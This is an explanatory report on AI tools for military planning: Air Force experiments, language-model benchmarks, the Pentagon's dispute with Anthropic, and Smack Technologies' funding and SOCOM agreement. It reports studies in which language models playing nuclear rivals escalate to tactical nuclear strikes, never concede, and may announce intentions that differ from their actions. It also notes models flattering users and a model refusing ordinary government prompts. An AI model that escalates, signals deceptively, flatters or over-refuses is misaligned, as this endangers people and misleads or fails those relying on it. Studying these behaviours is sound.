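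Some of these caveats also count in the software's favor. Staffs in a war with China would also be tired, short of time and dealing with forces they had not trained with, so a program that retains all 20 pages would be useful. DASH 3 is good evidence that software can beat hurried non-specialists at a well-defined task when it has clean data, but much weaker evidence that it can beat an experienced joint staff with a week to plan.

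First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part, called some of the outputs "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point. This is compatible with the 97 per cent figure, since a workable plan can still need improvement. Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational use.

### Joining the decisions together

The Air Force divides command into 52 decisions in four areas, including battle planning and battle management, according to DefenseScoop. Its experiments have concentrated on the 13 decisions in battle management, one of which was tested in DASH 3. These experiments mostly test what Markoff calls the dynamic horizon, where people deal with what is happening now, and they provide little evidence about a six-month plan.

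In May 2026, at an event called MASH, the Air Force joined the three decisions from the 2025 experiments into one sequence. One tool proposed actions against a target, another company's tool matched weapons to those actions, and a third added supporting forces. Software from the Air Force Research Laboratory passed data between them. Captain Adam Sochia, a battle manager, said his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task a week earlier and could now do five or six in that time, as Henley reported in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*.

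That is one user's impression after a week of practice. Ohlund told DefenseScoop, in *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, that analysts were still working on the data, and he described only "initial trends" towards faster decisions. Neither article gives the share of plans that would have worked.

That share matters more when tools depend on each other. If each of three tools is right 97 per cent of the time, and nobody catches the errors in between, the final result is right about 91 per cent of the time. With 13 tools, that falls to about 67 per cent. These figures assume that errors are independent and that any one of them spoils the plan, which is too pessimistic for small errors. Even so, a high score on one step is weak evidence that the whole plan is right.

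Another DASH followed in July 2026. According to Henley, in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, the rules of engagement, which govern when troops may use force, changed while the crews were working. That is a welcome addition, because a rule change can forbid a plan that was lawful hours earlier. The official account contains no performance figures. Ohlund said that the experiments were moving towards ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. A count of "viable" plans will be a poor measure for those problems, because ten plans might all be viable while only one makes strategic sense.

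### Thunderforge and the targeting agents

The Pentagon has also commissioned planning tools based on large language models (LLMs), but the public record mostly describes what they are meant to do. In March 2025, the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the military, chose the data company Scale AI to lead a prototype called Thunderforge. Its software agents, programs that use a language model to carry out several steps on their own, would help staffs draft plans, test them in wargames and decide where to send forces. The first planned users were the US commands for the Indo-Pacific and Europe. Because these commands plan whole campaigns, Thunderforge is closer in scale to Omega than anything in the DASH series is, but the contract announcement reported no results.

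*Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (Tucker, 2026) describes another tool that uses software agents. Its goal is believable because a few seconds would be in line with the speeds in DASH 2. But it is still a goal, and reaching it would not show that the new targets are the right ones. Tucker also reports continuing concerns about the power of such agents and how to govern them.

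### How well language models analyse a mission

Scale AI has since published the most detailed test of language models on a planning task, though it doesn't test Thunderforge itself. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on mission analysis, the step before a staff develops courses of action. Experts invented ten crises and wrote a packet of ten to twelve documents for each, with gaps and contradictions left in. They also wrote a list of 1,257 items, each a requirement that a sound analysis should meet or a mistake it should avoid. Another model then marked the models' briefs against the list.

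The best model, Muse Spark 1.3, got 62 per cent of the items right. Across the main group of 16 models, the pass rate depended heavily on how much reasoning an item needed:

| Where the answer comes from | Share of required points made |
|---|---|
| One document states it | 58% |
| The planner must combine several facts | 49% |
| The planner must infer it | 33% |

In one scenario, American forces protect civilians in Cuba while their headquarters quietly prepares for possible regime change. A good planner should notice that these two jobs conflict, because any sign of preparation for regime change would make protecting civilians look like a pretext for invasion. No document states the whole conclusion, so the planner has to infer it. Claude Opus 5's brief listed the regime's weaknesses and separately called for publishing evidence of the killings, but it never explained how protecting civilians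 would weaken the regime.

At least 60 per cent of the missed points were omissions, and fewer than 2 per cent were false or unsupported statements. This is a different problem from General Claude's infrared weapon. An officer who checks every sentence of such a brief may find nothing wrong, because the problem is missing information. Models did especially badly at anticipating what the commander would need to know later, with a pass rate of 31 per cent.

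They also made about four of the listed mistakes in each brief, such as treating an unconfirmed report as fact. A planner who relies on such a report may send aircraft to an empty field.

The test's 3,000-word limit caused some of the omissions. Without it, GPT-6 Astra's score rose by 0.08 and GPT-5.4's by 0.12, on a scale where a perfect brief scores 1. Extra reasoning effort had no consistent effect, but stronger models usually did better than weaker ones from the same company, so scores will probably rise as models improve.

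The test has no human score for comparison because, Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues explain, a planning team would need a week or more to write one brief. A staff of majors might score 90 per cent or 55, so nobody can say whether 62 is poor. When four trained planners marked the same 190 items, they split two against two on 26 of them. Scale AI sells AI to the military, so it has an interest in the subject, though a low top score is unlikely to help its sales. The company released the scenarios and the marked briefs, so others can check its work.

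Knowing military doctrine is much easier for a model than applying it. In *Offline Multimodal Large Language Models for Decision Support in Air Operations* (2026), a small model that could look up doctrine answered eight of ten questions correctly in about seven minutes. Four Brazilian Air Force analysts scored between eight and ten and took 15 to 42 minutes. The test had too few questions to rank the model or the analysts, and it did not require writing a plan.

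### Payne's nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London tested how language models choose a strategy, a step that comes after mission analysis. He had three models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides chose at the same time from 30 actions ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Each model first assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's move, then announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the stated intention. The game occasionally replaced an action with a more violent one to represent an accident.

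| Model | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |

The percentages also include games that each model played against a copy of itself. Tactical weapons here are those meant for the battlefield rather than for an all-out exchange against the other side's homeland. All-out war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice because the accident rule moved an already extreme choice to the top of the list.

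Eight of the 30 actions were concessions, ranging from a minimal one to surrender. No model ever chose one, though losing models sometimes reduced the violence. Nuclear threats seldom worked, since opponents backed down after only a quarter of nuclear-level moves.

GPT-5.2's behaviour changed most with the deadline. In open-ended games, it rarely used nuclear weapons and was so restrained that its opponents began to ignore its threats. In games with a fixed last turn, it used nuclear weapons every time. Payne concludes that a model that seems safe in one time frame may be dangerous in another. He concedes that only some scenarios had deadlines, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the change.

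There are other reasons not to read the results as a forecast. Every game had a winner, and some scenarios told the leaders that backing down would lose them their allies. One of the two leaders had a reputation for taking risks. No humans played the same games, so the models' rates of nuclear use can't be compared directly with human rates, although Payne cites an earlier study by Max Lamparth and colleagues in which models were more aggressive than human experts in a US–China crisis. Payne's three models are also older than those in MA-Bench. These limits are less likely to account for the models' refusal to concede than for the number of nuclear strikes, because all three models refused in every scenario.

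These findings matter most for a model that chooses the strategy, as Payne's players did when they decided whether to threaten, attack or compromise. A scheduling program receives a list of targets, aircraft and times after people have chosen the strategy, and it can't start a nuclear war if no nuclear weapon is on the list. It can still escalate in smaller ways. For example, a program that earns points for every radar destroyed might strike one that also warns the enemy of nuclear attack, and the enemy could take that as preparation for a first strike. A commander can prevent this by putting the radar off limits, if someone knows what it does.

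Omega probably falls between the two, because Markoff says it produces objectives as well as tasks. Payne's results would apply to it more strongly if a language model proposes those objectives than if a commander supplies them.

### Plans against a simulated enemy

Researchers have used language models to draft courses of action since at least 2024, when COA-GPT did so quickly with GPT-4 Turbo. *WARBENCH* (2026) criticises the usual practice of grading such systems by tactical success. A model that scores well on enemy casualties or captured ground may simply have learned to fight a war of attrition, and these scores don't measure whether its plan was legal.

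Smack trains its models by reinforcement learning in simulation, a method that RAND's *Understanding the Limits of Artificial Intelligence for Warfighters* examines for planning air missions. The method can give a headquarters a new flight plan in seconds instead of minutes, though not always the best one. RAND suggests that operators act on the quick plan and use the time gained to make a better one by their usual methods. This is sensible for a diverted aircraft, which can be redirected, but less useful for a missile that has already been launched from a ship. RAND also wants the Air Force to train AI specialists who understand mission planning, because people without that knowledge may miss bad behaviour and reward the wrong things.

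*Autonomous generation of different courses of action in mechanized combat operations* (2025) reports that a computer can search for and simulate alternative courses of action during a ground battle, in some cases quickly enough to give the commander a complete analysis. In other cases, the software would have to show results as they arrive. The study leaves open whether partial results could be a starting point when the plan has to change, which matters for any tool meant to repair plans.

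A plan's success in testing also depends on the strength of the simulated opponent. Vidra, Kapanova and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Course-of-Action Generation*, fixed one side's plan in each of 50 invented scenarios and varied the opponent. The plans won 46 times when the opponent made a single random response, but 41 times when it could draw eight responses and use the one with the highest quality score. A more elaborate planner, with five programs proposing plans and others attacking them, also won 41 times.

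These were simple programs choosing from a small set of actions, and a formula decided the fights, so the win rates don't show how the programs would perform in real operations. The useful result is the direction of the change. Vidra and colleagues also found a fault in their own test. The setting meant to vary how each scenario was framed had no effect on the plans, so a check on whether framing mattered returned exactly zero, which could have been mistaken for robustness. *AdvPlan-Bench* (2026), a similar test, comes with a warning against using it for real planning and a call for experts to validate it.

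*IFPV* (2026) found, in a small comparison, that rankings made by reading plans differed from the plans' performance in a detailed simulation. A language model and human experts each ranked seven machine-made plans on paper before the researchers simulated them. The plan that the model ranked fourth failed with heavy losses once the simulated defenders reacted. Another plan, which the model had ranked low, worked because it avoided enemy fire and used its escorts well. The experts' ranking was closer to the simulation's, but they also ranked another plan above the one that performed best. A reader can't tell from a plan exactly how many seconds an aircraft will spend within range of a missile. However, the simulation may have errors, and seven plans are a very small sample.

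### What good evidence would require

Blind grading would be the easiest improvement. A clerk could copy human and machine plans into the same template so that graders couldn't tell them apart by layout. Several experienced planners would then grade each plan independently and publish how often they disagreed. Testers should publish every tool's scores, including those of the worst. The human side should include a trained joint staff with its normal equipment, as well as the hurried battle managers of DASH 3, and the measured time should include an officer's checking and approval of the plan.

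The opposing team should have time to play against the software repeatedly, look for patterns in its plans and set traps. For example, if the software always sent tankers to the same safe area, it would lose them on the third or fourth day. Testers would not see this weakness from the first game alone.

Testers could then damage the data, for example by deleting a tenth of the enemy positions, delaying half of the reports by six hours and adding some launchers that don't exist. The human staff would get the same bad information. The most important measures would be how quickly the share of workable plans falls, and whether the software warns users that its information is contradictory or keeps producing schedules as if the data were sound. The best tool in DASH 3, by contrast, used only spreadsheets that a company had tidied in advance.

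Finally, real units would have to carry out some of the plans in exercises. Exercises are expensive, so the services could test only a few plans, and they should choose some of them at random instead of picking the most promising. An exercise might show that the tanker took 20 minutes longer to refuel six aircraft than the plan allowed, or that a ship never received its new orders.

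## The Pentagon's break with Anthropic and the money for military AI, March to August 2026

Smack raised $93 million without publishing tests of that kind. It announced the funding in two steps, in March and August 2026. Between those dates, the Pentagon was removing Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose language model, from its systems after a dispute with the company. Markoff says the dispute made the armed services more eager for his product.

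### The two limits

In July 2025, the Pentagon's AI office gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The dispute began that autumn, when the two sides discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and make Claude available to the military and its contractors "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

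Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave the company's reasons in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). He wrote that today's models are not reliable enough for weapons that choose and attack targets with no human involved, though he thought such weapons might one day be critical to national defence. His complaint about surveillance was partly with the law, which already lets the government buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant. AI could assemble those scattered records into a full picture of anyone's life.

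Neither limit would have stopped Claude from drafting a campaign plan for officers to approve. Amodei listed operational planning among the Pentagon's existing uses of Claude.

Emil Michael, the under secretary who took over the Pentagon's AI work in August 2025, describes much wider restrictions. He told Pirate Wires in March 2026 that he had found 25 pages of things he couldn't do, including using Claude to plan missile or bomb attacks. The two men may be describing different stages of the talks.

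Michael objected mainly that nobody could list every exception in advance for a department of three million people. He put hypothetical cases to Anthropic's negotiators, and they granted an exception for a drone swarm attacking a sleeping base, when only an automated laser could respond in time. For a missile attack that left 90 seconds to act, he says, they suggested that he call them whenever he needed an exception. An Anthropic spokesperson called a similar account of the talks "patently false" and said the company had agreed to missile defence, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic*.

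Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the military had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he noted was illegal, or in autonomous weapons that work without human involvement, DW reported. The two sides therefore seemed to want much the same thing, but they disagreed about who should decide what those terms meant. Michael, for example, wanted automated weapons in orbit to shoot down missiles because no person could aim and fire them quickly enough. Anthropic complained that wording in the Pentagon's last offer would let the military disregard the safeguards "at will", according to Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026).

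Trust between the Pentagon and Anthropic had already weakened after the American raid of 3 January that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Michael says that an Anthropic executive asked Palantir how Claude had been used in the raid, and implied that the company might withdraw the software if it disapproved. Anthropic denies this and says it has discussed only routine technical matters with its partners. Neither side disputed in court that Amodei had later told the Pentagon he did not object to Claude's use in the raid.

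### What the label did

On 24 February 2026, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. If it refused, he would declare the company a supply-chain risk or use a Cold War law, the Defense Production Act, to make it supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei called the threats contradictory, since one treated Claude as a danger and the other as essential. He refused on 26 February.

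The next day, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, but gave agencies that depended on them six months to do so. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. He signed the formal decision on 3 March. The Pentagon's chief information officer then gave its offices 180 days, until about the start of September, to remove Claude.

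A supply-chain risk is a supplier whose product could let someone disrupt or spy on a government system. The label bars the supplier's products from sensitive Pentagon systems, even as components of another company's product. In *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026), Amodei argued that the label covered only the use of Claude in work for the Pentagon, so a contractor could still use Claude for other customers. This interpretation was much narrower than Hegseth's announcement. Anthropic still says that the label has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

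Hegseth had applied the label in two decisions, each under a different law, and the courts have struck down one and upheld the other. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down the decision under the older law, which concerns sabotage by an adversary. She found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism, and blocked Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other decision by two votes to one. That decision was made under a 2018 law that covers manipulation of a product by "any person", and the majority held that a company's motives don't matter, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

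The judges also emphasised different technical facts. Lin found that Anthropic could not access, change or switch off a copy of Claude once the Pentagon had installed it. The appeals judges replied, in effect, that the military will need newer versions, and that Anthropic shapes how each one behaves through training. Both points are right. The Pentagon tests each version before using it. These tests should reveal a model that refuses ordinary military requests, but they can miss rare failures. In 2025, the commercial version of Claude did refuse some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem.

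Lin pointed out that the Pentagon could have stopped buying Claude without using the label. Amodei had offered to help it switch to another supplier. The label also kept Claude out of what other companies sell to the Pentagon.

The administration has not been entirely consistent. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received its letter, Michael emailed Amodei a draft contract and wrote that they were "very close". Lin also cited news reports that the National Security Agency, a Pentagon agency, had begun using Anthropic's newer Mythos model in April. But a senior Pentagon official reaffirmed the blacklist in September, despite comments by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick (Curi, 2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*).

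Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The request was still pending on 20 November, and the label upheld in September remained in force.

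### Small suppliers

The quarrel gave the Pentagon a reason to want more suppliers. Defense One reported that Michael told reporters the episode over the Maduro raid was "a whoa moment" because officials saw how much they depended on one software company and had no alternative.

Markoff told Reuters reporter Mike Stone that the fallout led to conversations with the Marine Corps and the Navy that spring, and that both pressed Smack to speed up production. He is the only named source for this account, though it may well be true. Smack had announced its first military contracts by 2 March, so the pressure probably came from existing customers who wanted faster delivery of a product they were already testing.

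Smack could not simply take Claude's place either, because officers who had used it to summarise intelligence reports or write code needed another model that could do those things. In June, the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI for its classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). These are general models from much larger companies, so Smack probably gained more from the Pentagon's new wish for variety than from Claude's departure.

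For some small suppliers, the break was mainly an expense. A company of 20 people that sells the Pentagon a logistics tool built on Claude, for example, would have to replace the model, adjust everything that relied on Claude's way of answering, and test the product again, all of which would take its engineers away from improving it. Lawyers at Blank Rome advise contractors to consider whether to drop Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. Dropping them goes further than Amodei's reading of the label requires, but it may cost a small company less than tracing where its staff use Claude.

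Small companies also have less room to bargain. In January, Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every Pentagon contract for AI services. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented in the appeals case, warned that whoever replaces Anthropic will have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. Anthropic could refuse and still sell Claude to businesses around the world, but Smack has built its product for the military and would have few other customers.

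### Specialised or general models

Defense One set out the case for military-specific models in March 2026, during the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic. Supporters of such models argue that general language models are bad at timing and geography, depend on distant data centres and answer confidently when they are wrong. Most of the people making the case there sell specialised AI or invest in companies that do, but some of their points are strong.

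The complaint about timing depends on whether the model has tools. Suppose a missile has to fly 2,700 kilometres at 800 kilometres an hour and hit a radar at 02:15. The flight takes 3 hours, 22 minutes and 30 seconds, so the missile must launch at 22:52:30 the night before. A language model without tools might get the subtraction wrong, and a plan with a thousand such calculations would probably contain a few errors. If the model writes a correct short program to do the calculations, all thousand will be right.

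Choosing targets is harder than subtracting times. In the Mosul example, there are 1.86 million ways to assign five weapons to twenty targets, which a laptop can check in seconds. With twenty weapons and twenty targets, there are about 2.4 billion billion possible assignments, too many to check one by one. A method published in 1955 can still find the best assignment in a fraction of a second, as long as the value of each strike doesn't depend on the others.

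In a real plan it often does, because aircraft share tankers and jammers. Planners then need a *solver*, a program that takes a list of requirements and searches for a schedule that meets them. The leading general models of late 2026 can write such a list, run the solver, read the result and correct their mistakes.

The list of requirements is now the weak point. If the model omits the jamming aircraft's need for a tanker, the solver will return a schedule that looks sound but in which the aircraft runs out of fuel. The many omissions in Scale AI's test of mission analysis suggest that this is a real danger. Smack's developers can add the tanker rule to the simulator once, and the models will train with it from then on, but someone still has to think of the rule first.

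Specialist models also have an advantage in speed in some cases. A small trained network can choose an action in a fraction of a second, while a general model that writes a program, runs it and checks the answer may take several minutes. That delay matters a great deal when an aircraft is in the air and its target has moved, but hardly at all for a plan that would take a staff a month.

Nobody has published a comparison between Omega and a general model with a solver. The two approaches are more alike than the sales pitch implies, because Smack also combines trained models with explicit optimisation.

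The argument about data centres is strongest for troops in the field. Sherman Williams, who invests in defence start-ups through AIN Ventures, told Defense One that a model 85 per cent as capable as GPT-5 is better than GPT-5 if it works over a broken network and troops can't reach the data centre running GPT-5. Data centres may also be targets. Defense One reported that Iran targeted an Amazon facility in Bahrain.

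A headquarters, by contrast, can have its own servers or a protected link to them, and the military has run Claude on classified networks since 2024. Some general models can also run without a giant data centre. Williams says many of the new defence companies adapt open-source models, which a customer can download and run on its own machines. OpenAI's reliance on the cloud is partly deliberate. Katrina Mulligan, its head of national security work, said the company's contract limits the Pentagon to cloud access so that nobody can build the models directly into weapons.

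Jason Rathje, who runs the public-sector business of the AI company webAI, says that defence organisations want to own the model, the data and the machines it runs on. The Anthropic affair makes this more persuasive, but the argument is about contracts and could apply equally to a general model that the Pentagon ran itself. A specialised model whose maker controlled the updates would leave the military just as dependent.

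Overconfidence is harder to judge. Pete Walker, a retired Navy commander who now works for the defence company IntelliGenesis, says that large models tend to give users the answers they want. He thinks the problem is treatable, and his company is developing a way to make language models challenge a user's assumptions. In Scale AI's test, false statements were a much smaller problem than omissions, though models sometimes treated an unconfirmed report as fact.

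Specialised models can also be overconfident. KataGo kept playing normally while a much weaker program led it into a losing position. A planning model can likewise produce an ordinary-looking schedule for a situation far outside its training, and the officer will have no sign that anything is wrong unless the developers have added a warning.

Smack calls itself "the first frontier AI lab for national security". A frontier lab usually means a company that trains the most capable general models, such as Anthropic or OpenAI. Greg Sands, whose firm Costanoa Ventures co-led both funding rounds Smack announced in 2026, says the right military model is more likely to be "small and physics-based than large and language-based". By that description, Smack isn't a frontier lab in the usual sense, though the company may mean that it leads its own field.

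### Investors and growth

The $32 million that Smack announced on 2 March combined a seed round, a start-up's first substantial funding, with the larger Series A that followed. Point72 Ventures led the seed round, and Geodesic Capital and Costanoa led the Series A. Other investors included Felicis, First In and Bloomberg Beta. The company planned to spend the money on technical leaders and on research and development for both its products.

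Smack Technologies raised a $61 million Series B in August, led by Costanoa and First In, according to its *Smack Raises $61 Million Series B to Bring Intelligent Autonomy* (2026). The round brought its total funding to over $90 million. Smack said it would use the money to build hardware for Alpha, extend its models to more kinds of military work and recruit researchers and engineers. Stone reported that Smack would also use it to speed up production of Omega.

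Nine of the eleven investors named in August, including both leaders of the new round, had also appeared in the March announcement. They had presumably seen more of the software than outsiders had, and they invested again. But existing investors also gain when a new round values their earlier shares highly, so a round led by an outsider would have been a better sign. Smack did not disclose the valuation, which would be $305 million if the investors bought a fifth of the company for $61 million, or $610 million if they bought a tenth.

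The investors' praise needs the same caution. Arthur Karell of First In describes Smack as leading the production of AI models ready for combat now, a strong claim about a company whose known military contracts were for prototypes. Sands says Smack is the first team his firm has seen capture experts' knowledge in a training environment and turn it into models that work everywhere from headquarters to the front. He owns part of the company, though he may also know of results it keeps private.

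Smack grew from 19 employees in April to 51 in August, Stone reported, and planned to have about 85 by the end of the year. The $32 million announced in March would explain much of the hiring even without extra military demand, though The Next Web treats the growth as a sign of such demand.

Contracts bring in much less than investors do, as far as anyone outside can tell:

| Money | Amount | Kind |
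|---|---|---|
| Smack, seed and Series A | $32 million | Investment |
| Smack, Series B | $61 million | Investment |
| Smack's contracts with the Joint Fires Network and the Marine Corps Warfighting Lab | "More than seven figures" together | Prototype contracts |
| Smack's agreement with SOCOM | Up to $7.5 million | Prototype agreement |
| Anthropic's agreement of July 2025 | Up to $200 million | Pentagon-wide AI work |
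| Scale AI's contract, reported in August 2026 | $500 million | Pentagon AI contract |

Taken literally, "more than seven figures" means at least $10 million, but a company with contracts that large would probably say "eight figures", so Smack most likely means more than $1 million. Investors have put about twelve times as much into Smack as the maximum SOCOM could pay under the October agreement.

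If each employee costs $300,000 a year, an assumed but reasonable figure, Smack's 85 employees cost $25.5 million a year. The whole SOCOM agreement would cover that for about three and a half months. The Series B alone would cover it for almost two and a half years, before any spending on computers or hardware. Many young technology companies rely on investment in this way. Smack has time to improve its software, but it will eventually need the military services to buy Omega in quantity.

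The larger awards also suggest that Omega could face competition. The Next Web reported that Scale AI's new contract was five times the size of its previous one. Scale AI also leads the Thunderforge planning project, so it is a likely rival for Omega's customers. The awards aren't exactly comparable, because the larger contracts cover far more than planning and the amounts for Anthropic and SOCOM are ceilings, which the government need not spend in full.

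### Alpha

Of Smack's products, Alpha best fits the company's argument for small models. It is a flexible screen worn on the forearm, with software meant to keep working when troops lose contact with headquarters. Markoff used to wear a whiteboard on his forearm and write on it with a grease pencil. He compares the new device to the sleeve on which an American football quarterback carries a list of plays (Terrill, 2026, *Defense startup raises $61 million to put AI into a wrist-worn display*). He prefers the forearm to a display in front of the eyes because glasses fog up in a humid jungle.

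The screen would show the enemy positions that sensors had reported and a few options for what to do next. Markoff says the harder task is deciding what information an operator needs. Smack wants the device to store the commander's intent (the purpose of the operation and the limits on how to achieve it) and what neighbouring units have agreed to do.

In the invented strait, a team might have orders to destroy a missile launcher at 02:15 so that a convoy can pass at 03:00. At 02:00 the team loses contact, and the launcher drives away. If the team's device showed only the original task, the team would have nothing to do. If it also held the convoy's timing and the neighbouring unit's area, it could suggest a second launcher within reach and warn the team not to cross into the other unit's fire. Markoff told Terrill that the aim is to give operators better information and leave the decisions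 to them.

The suggestion would be only as accurate as the last update before contact failed. If the neighbouring unit had since moved, the warning could cover the wrong ground, and the convoy might already have turned back. A useful display would therefore need to show how old each piece of information is. Headquarters would also have to work out later what each isolated team had decided to do.

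Alpha is much less advanced than Omega. Smack listed it as a product line in March, but Terrill reported in September that it had been in development for only about four months, a figure that probably refers to the device itself. Smack told Stone it aimed for 10 to 20 prototype units within six months, or by about February 2027. Markoff gave Terrill a slower schedule, with a working prototype within a year and possible contracts within two. Both schedules could hold if the early units are for testing the screen and the fit, before the software can run offline.

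## The agreement with Special Operations Command, October 2026

SOCOM's agreement with Smack is for Omega, the headquarters software, not Alpha. It is an other transaction agreement (OTA), a kind of US government agreement exempt from most procurement rules. SOCOM will pay at most $7.5 million. Markoff described the agreement to Vincent by email before Smack announced it on 26 October 2026.

That is a small sum for the Pentagon. The type of agreement matters more, because it may let SOCOM buy Omega in quantity later without inviting other companies to bid.

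### What Smack disclosed

The agreement is worth up to $7.5 million, so Smack could receive less. Under OTAs, the government often pays in stages so it can stop if the work disappoints. For example, if SOCOM offered $2.5 million each for a working version of Omega, a trial in an exercise, and connecting it to other systems, but stopped after the first stage, Smack would receive a third of the maximum.

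The gap between the ceiling and the payments can be much larger. The Army gave Microsoft an OTA worth up to $21.9 billion for augmented-reality headsets, then cut the programme back. By April 2025 it had committed about $1.4 billion, or 6 per cent of the ceiling, according to *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress.

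Vincent's article does not give the agreement's length, its milestones or the tests Omega has to pass. It does not identify the officers who will use the software or any company that competed for the work. Markoff is the only source for the terms, and the article quotes nobody from SOCOM.

The agreement's length would show how much work SOCOM is buying. If an employee costs $300,000 a year, $7.5 million pays for 25 people for one year or about eight for three years.

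The choice of users matters more. SOCOM's Tampa headquarters seldom runs missions itself, so it has less need to plan a joint campaign than the theatre special operations commands do. *Introduction to USSOCOM & SOF AT&L*, a 2021 slide deck by Innes, showed seven of these commands. A demonstration in Tampa would be easier to arrange but would prove less than one at the Pacific command in Hawaii. That command would give Omega the most relevant trial, because its staff would have to fit special forces into a plan full of bombers, ships and submarines.

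Federal records should eventually supply some of the missing facts. The Pentagon enters its OTAs in the Federal Procurement Data System, with the vendor's name and the money committed, but it normally withholds the entries from the public for 90 days, so an award from late October would appear in late January 2027. If SOCOM used a consortium, a group of firms that a manager runs on the government's behalf, the entry could list the manager as the vendor instead of the firm doing the work. GAO found this error in 395 of the 2,431 consortium records it checked from 2023 and 2024.

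### The law on prototypes

Congress first allowed OTAs in 1989, for research at DARPA, and later extended them to the whole Defense Department and to prototypes and production. The main rules are now in two sections of the U.S. Code. Section 4021 gives the basic authority and covers research. Section 4022, *Authority of the Department of Defense to carry out certain prototype projects*, covers prototypes and is presumably the basis for Smack's agreement.

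Section 4022 authorizes the directors of DARPA and the Defense Innovation Unit and the secretaries of the military departments to sign this type of agreement, and it lets the defence secretary designate others. SOCOM's authority would come from such a designation.

The project must also count as a prototype. The legal definition covers much more than a first machine built before production begins. It includes a proof of concept, a business process, a new military use for commercial technology, and "agile development activity", which means writing software in short cycles and revising it after each one. A staff's trial of Omega would fit several of these categories.

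The deal then has to meet one of four conditions:

- A "nontraditional defense contractor" or a nonprofit research institution does a significant part of the work.
- All the significant participants outside the government are small businesses or nontraditional contractors.
- Sources other than the federal government pay at least a third of the cost.
- The agency's senior procurement executive finds in writing that exceptional circumstances justify the arrangement.

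Smack probably meets the first two. A company counts as nontraditional if, for at least the past year, it has done no Pentagon work under the full federal cost accounting standards, so Smack can qualify even though its known customers are all military. Few companies of its size have done such work. GAO classes even Microsoft as nontraditional in its list of the ten vendors with the most OTA money.

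Once a deal qualifies, the Federal Acquisition Regulation, which sets standard terms on payment, accounting and intellectual property for ordinary federal purchases, does not apply. Under an OTA the two sides start instead from what GAO calls a "blank sheet of paper". They can agree that Smack keeps its normal accounting methods, or that SOCOM pays partly in advance. They also have to settle rights to intellectual property. If SOCOM's officers spend weeks correcting Omega's scenarios, for example, the agreement should specify whether Smack may use those corrections in what it sells to the Navy, and whether SOCOM may give them to a competitor.

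The U.S. Code still requires officials to use competition "to the maximum extent practicable", and the usual procurement-ethics law still applies. An agreement that provides for more than $5 million in payments must normally allow the Comptroller General, who heads GAO, to examine the company's records until three years after the final payment. The payment ceiling in Smack's agreement is high enough to trigger that requirement.

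But the exceptions favour newcomers. A company is exempt if it signed no other agreement with government audit rights in the previous year. If its only government agreements in that year were OTAs or similar deals, GAO can examine only the kinds of records that those agreements already opened to the government. An agency can also waive the requirement if it tells Congress why. Smack had earlier prototype deals with three services, but the audit terms aren't public, so GAO could have full, limited or no access to its records.

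### From prototype to production

SOCOM could give Smack a production award without considering anyone else if it originally chose Smack through competition and Smack has successfully completed the prototype. The production award can be another OTA or a standard contract.

Markoff's comments to Vincent do not make clear whether SOCOM considered other companies before choosing Smack. If it held a competition and was satisfied with the prototype, it could order Omega for all seven theatre commands without letting the losing companies compete again, even if one of them had a better product by then. If it approached only Smack, it would have to hold a competition or find another legal ground for buying from a single supplier. Being eligible for a follow-on order without a new competition may be worth more to Smack than the $7.5 million.

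Congress has loosened the production clause. Since December 2022, officials have been able to use it even if the original request for proposals didn't mention production. In December 2024, Congress defined a follow-on award as one to "produce, sustain, or otherwise implement" the results of a prototype for continued or expanded use by the Pentagon. That definition suits software, where production mostly means licences, updates and support.

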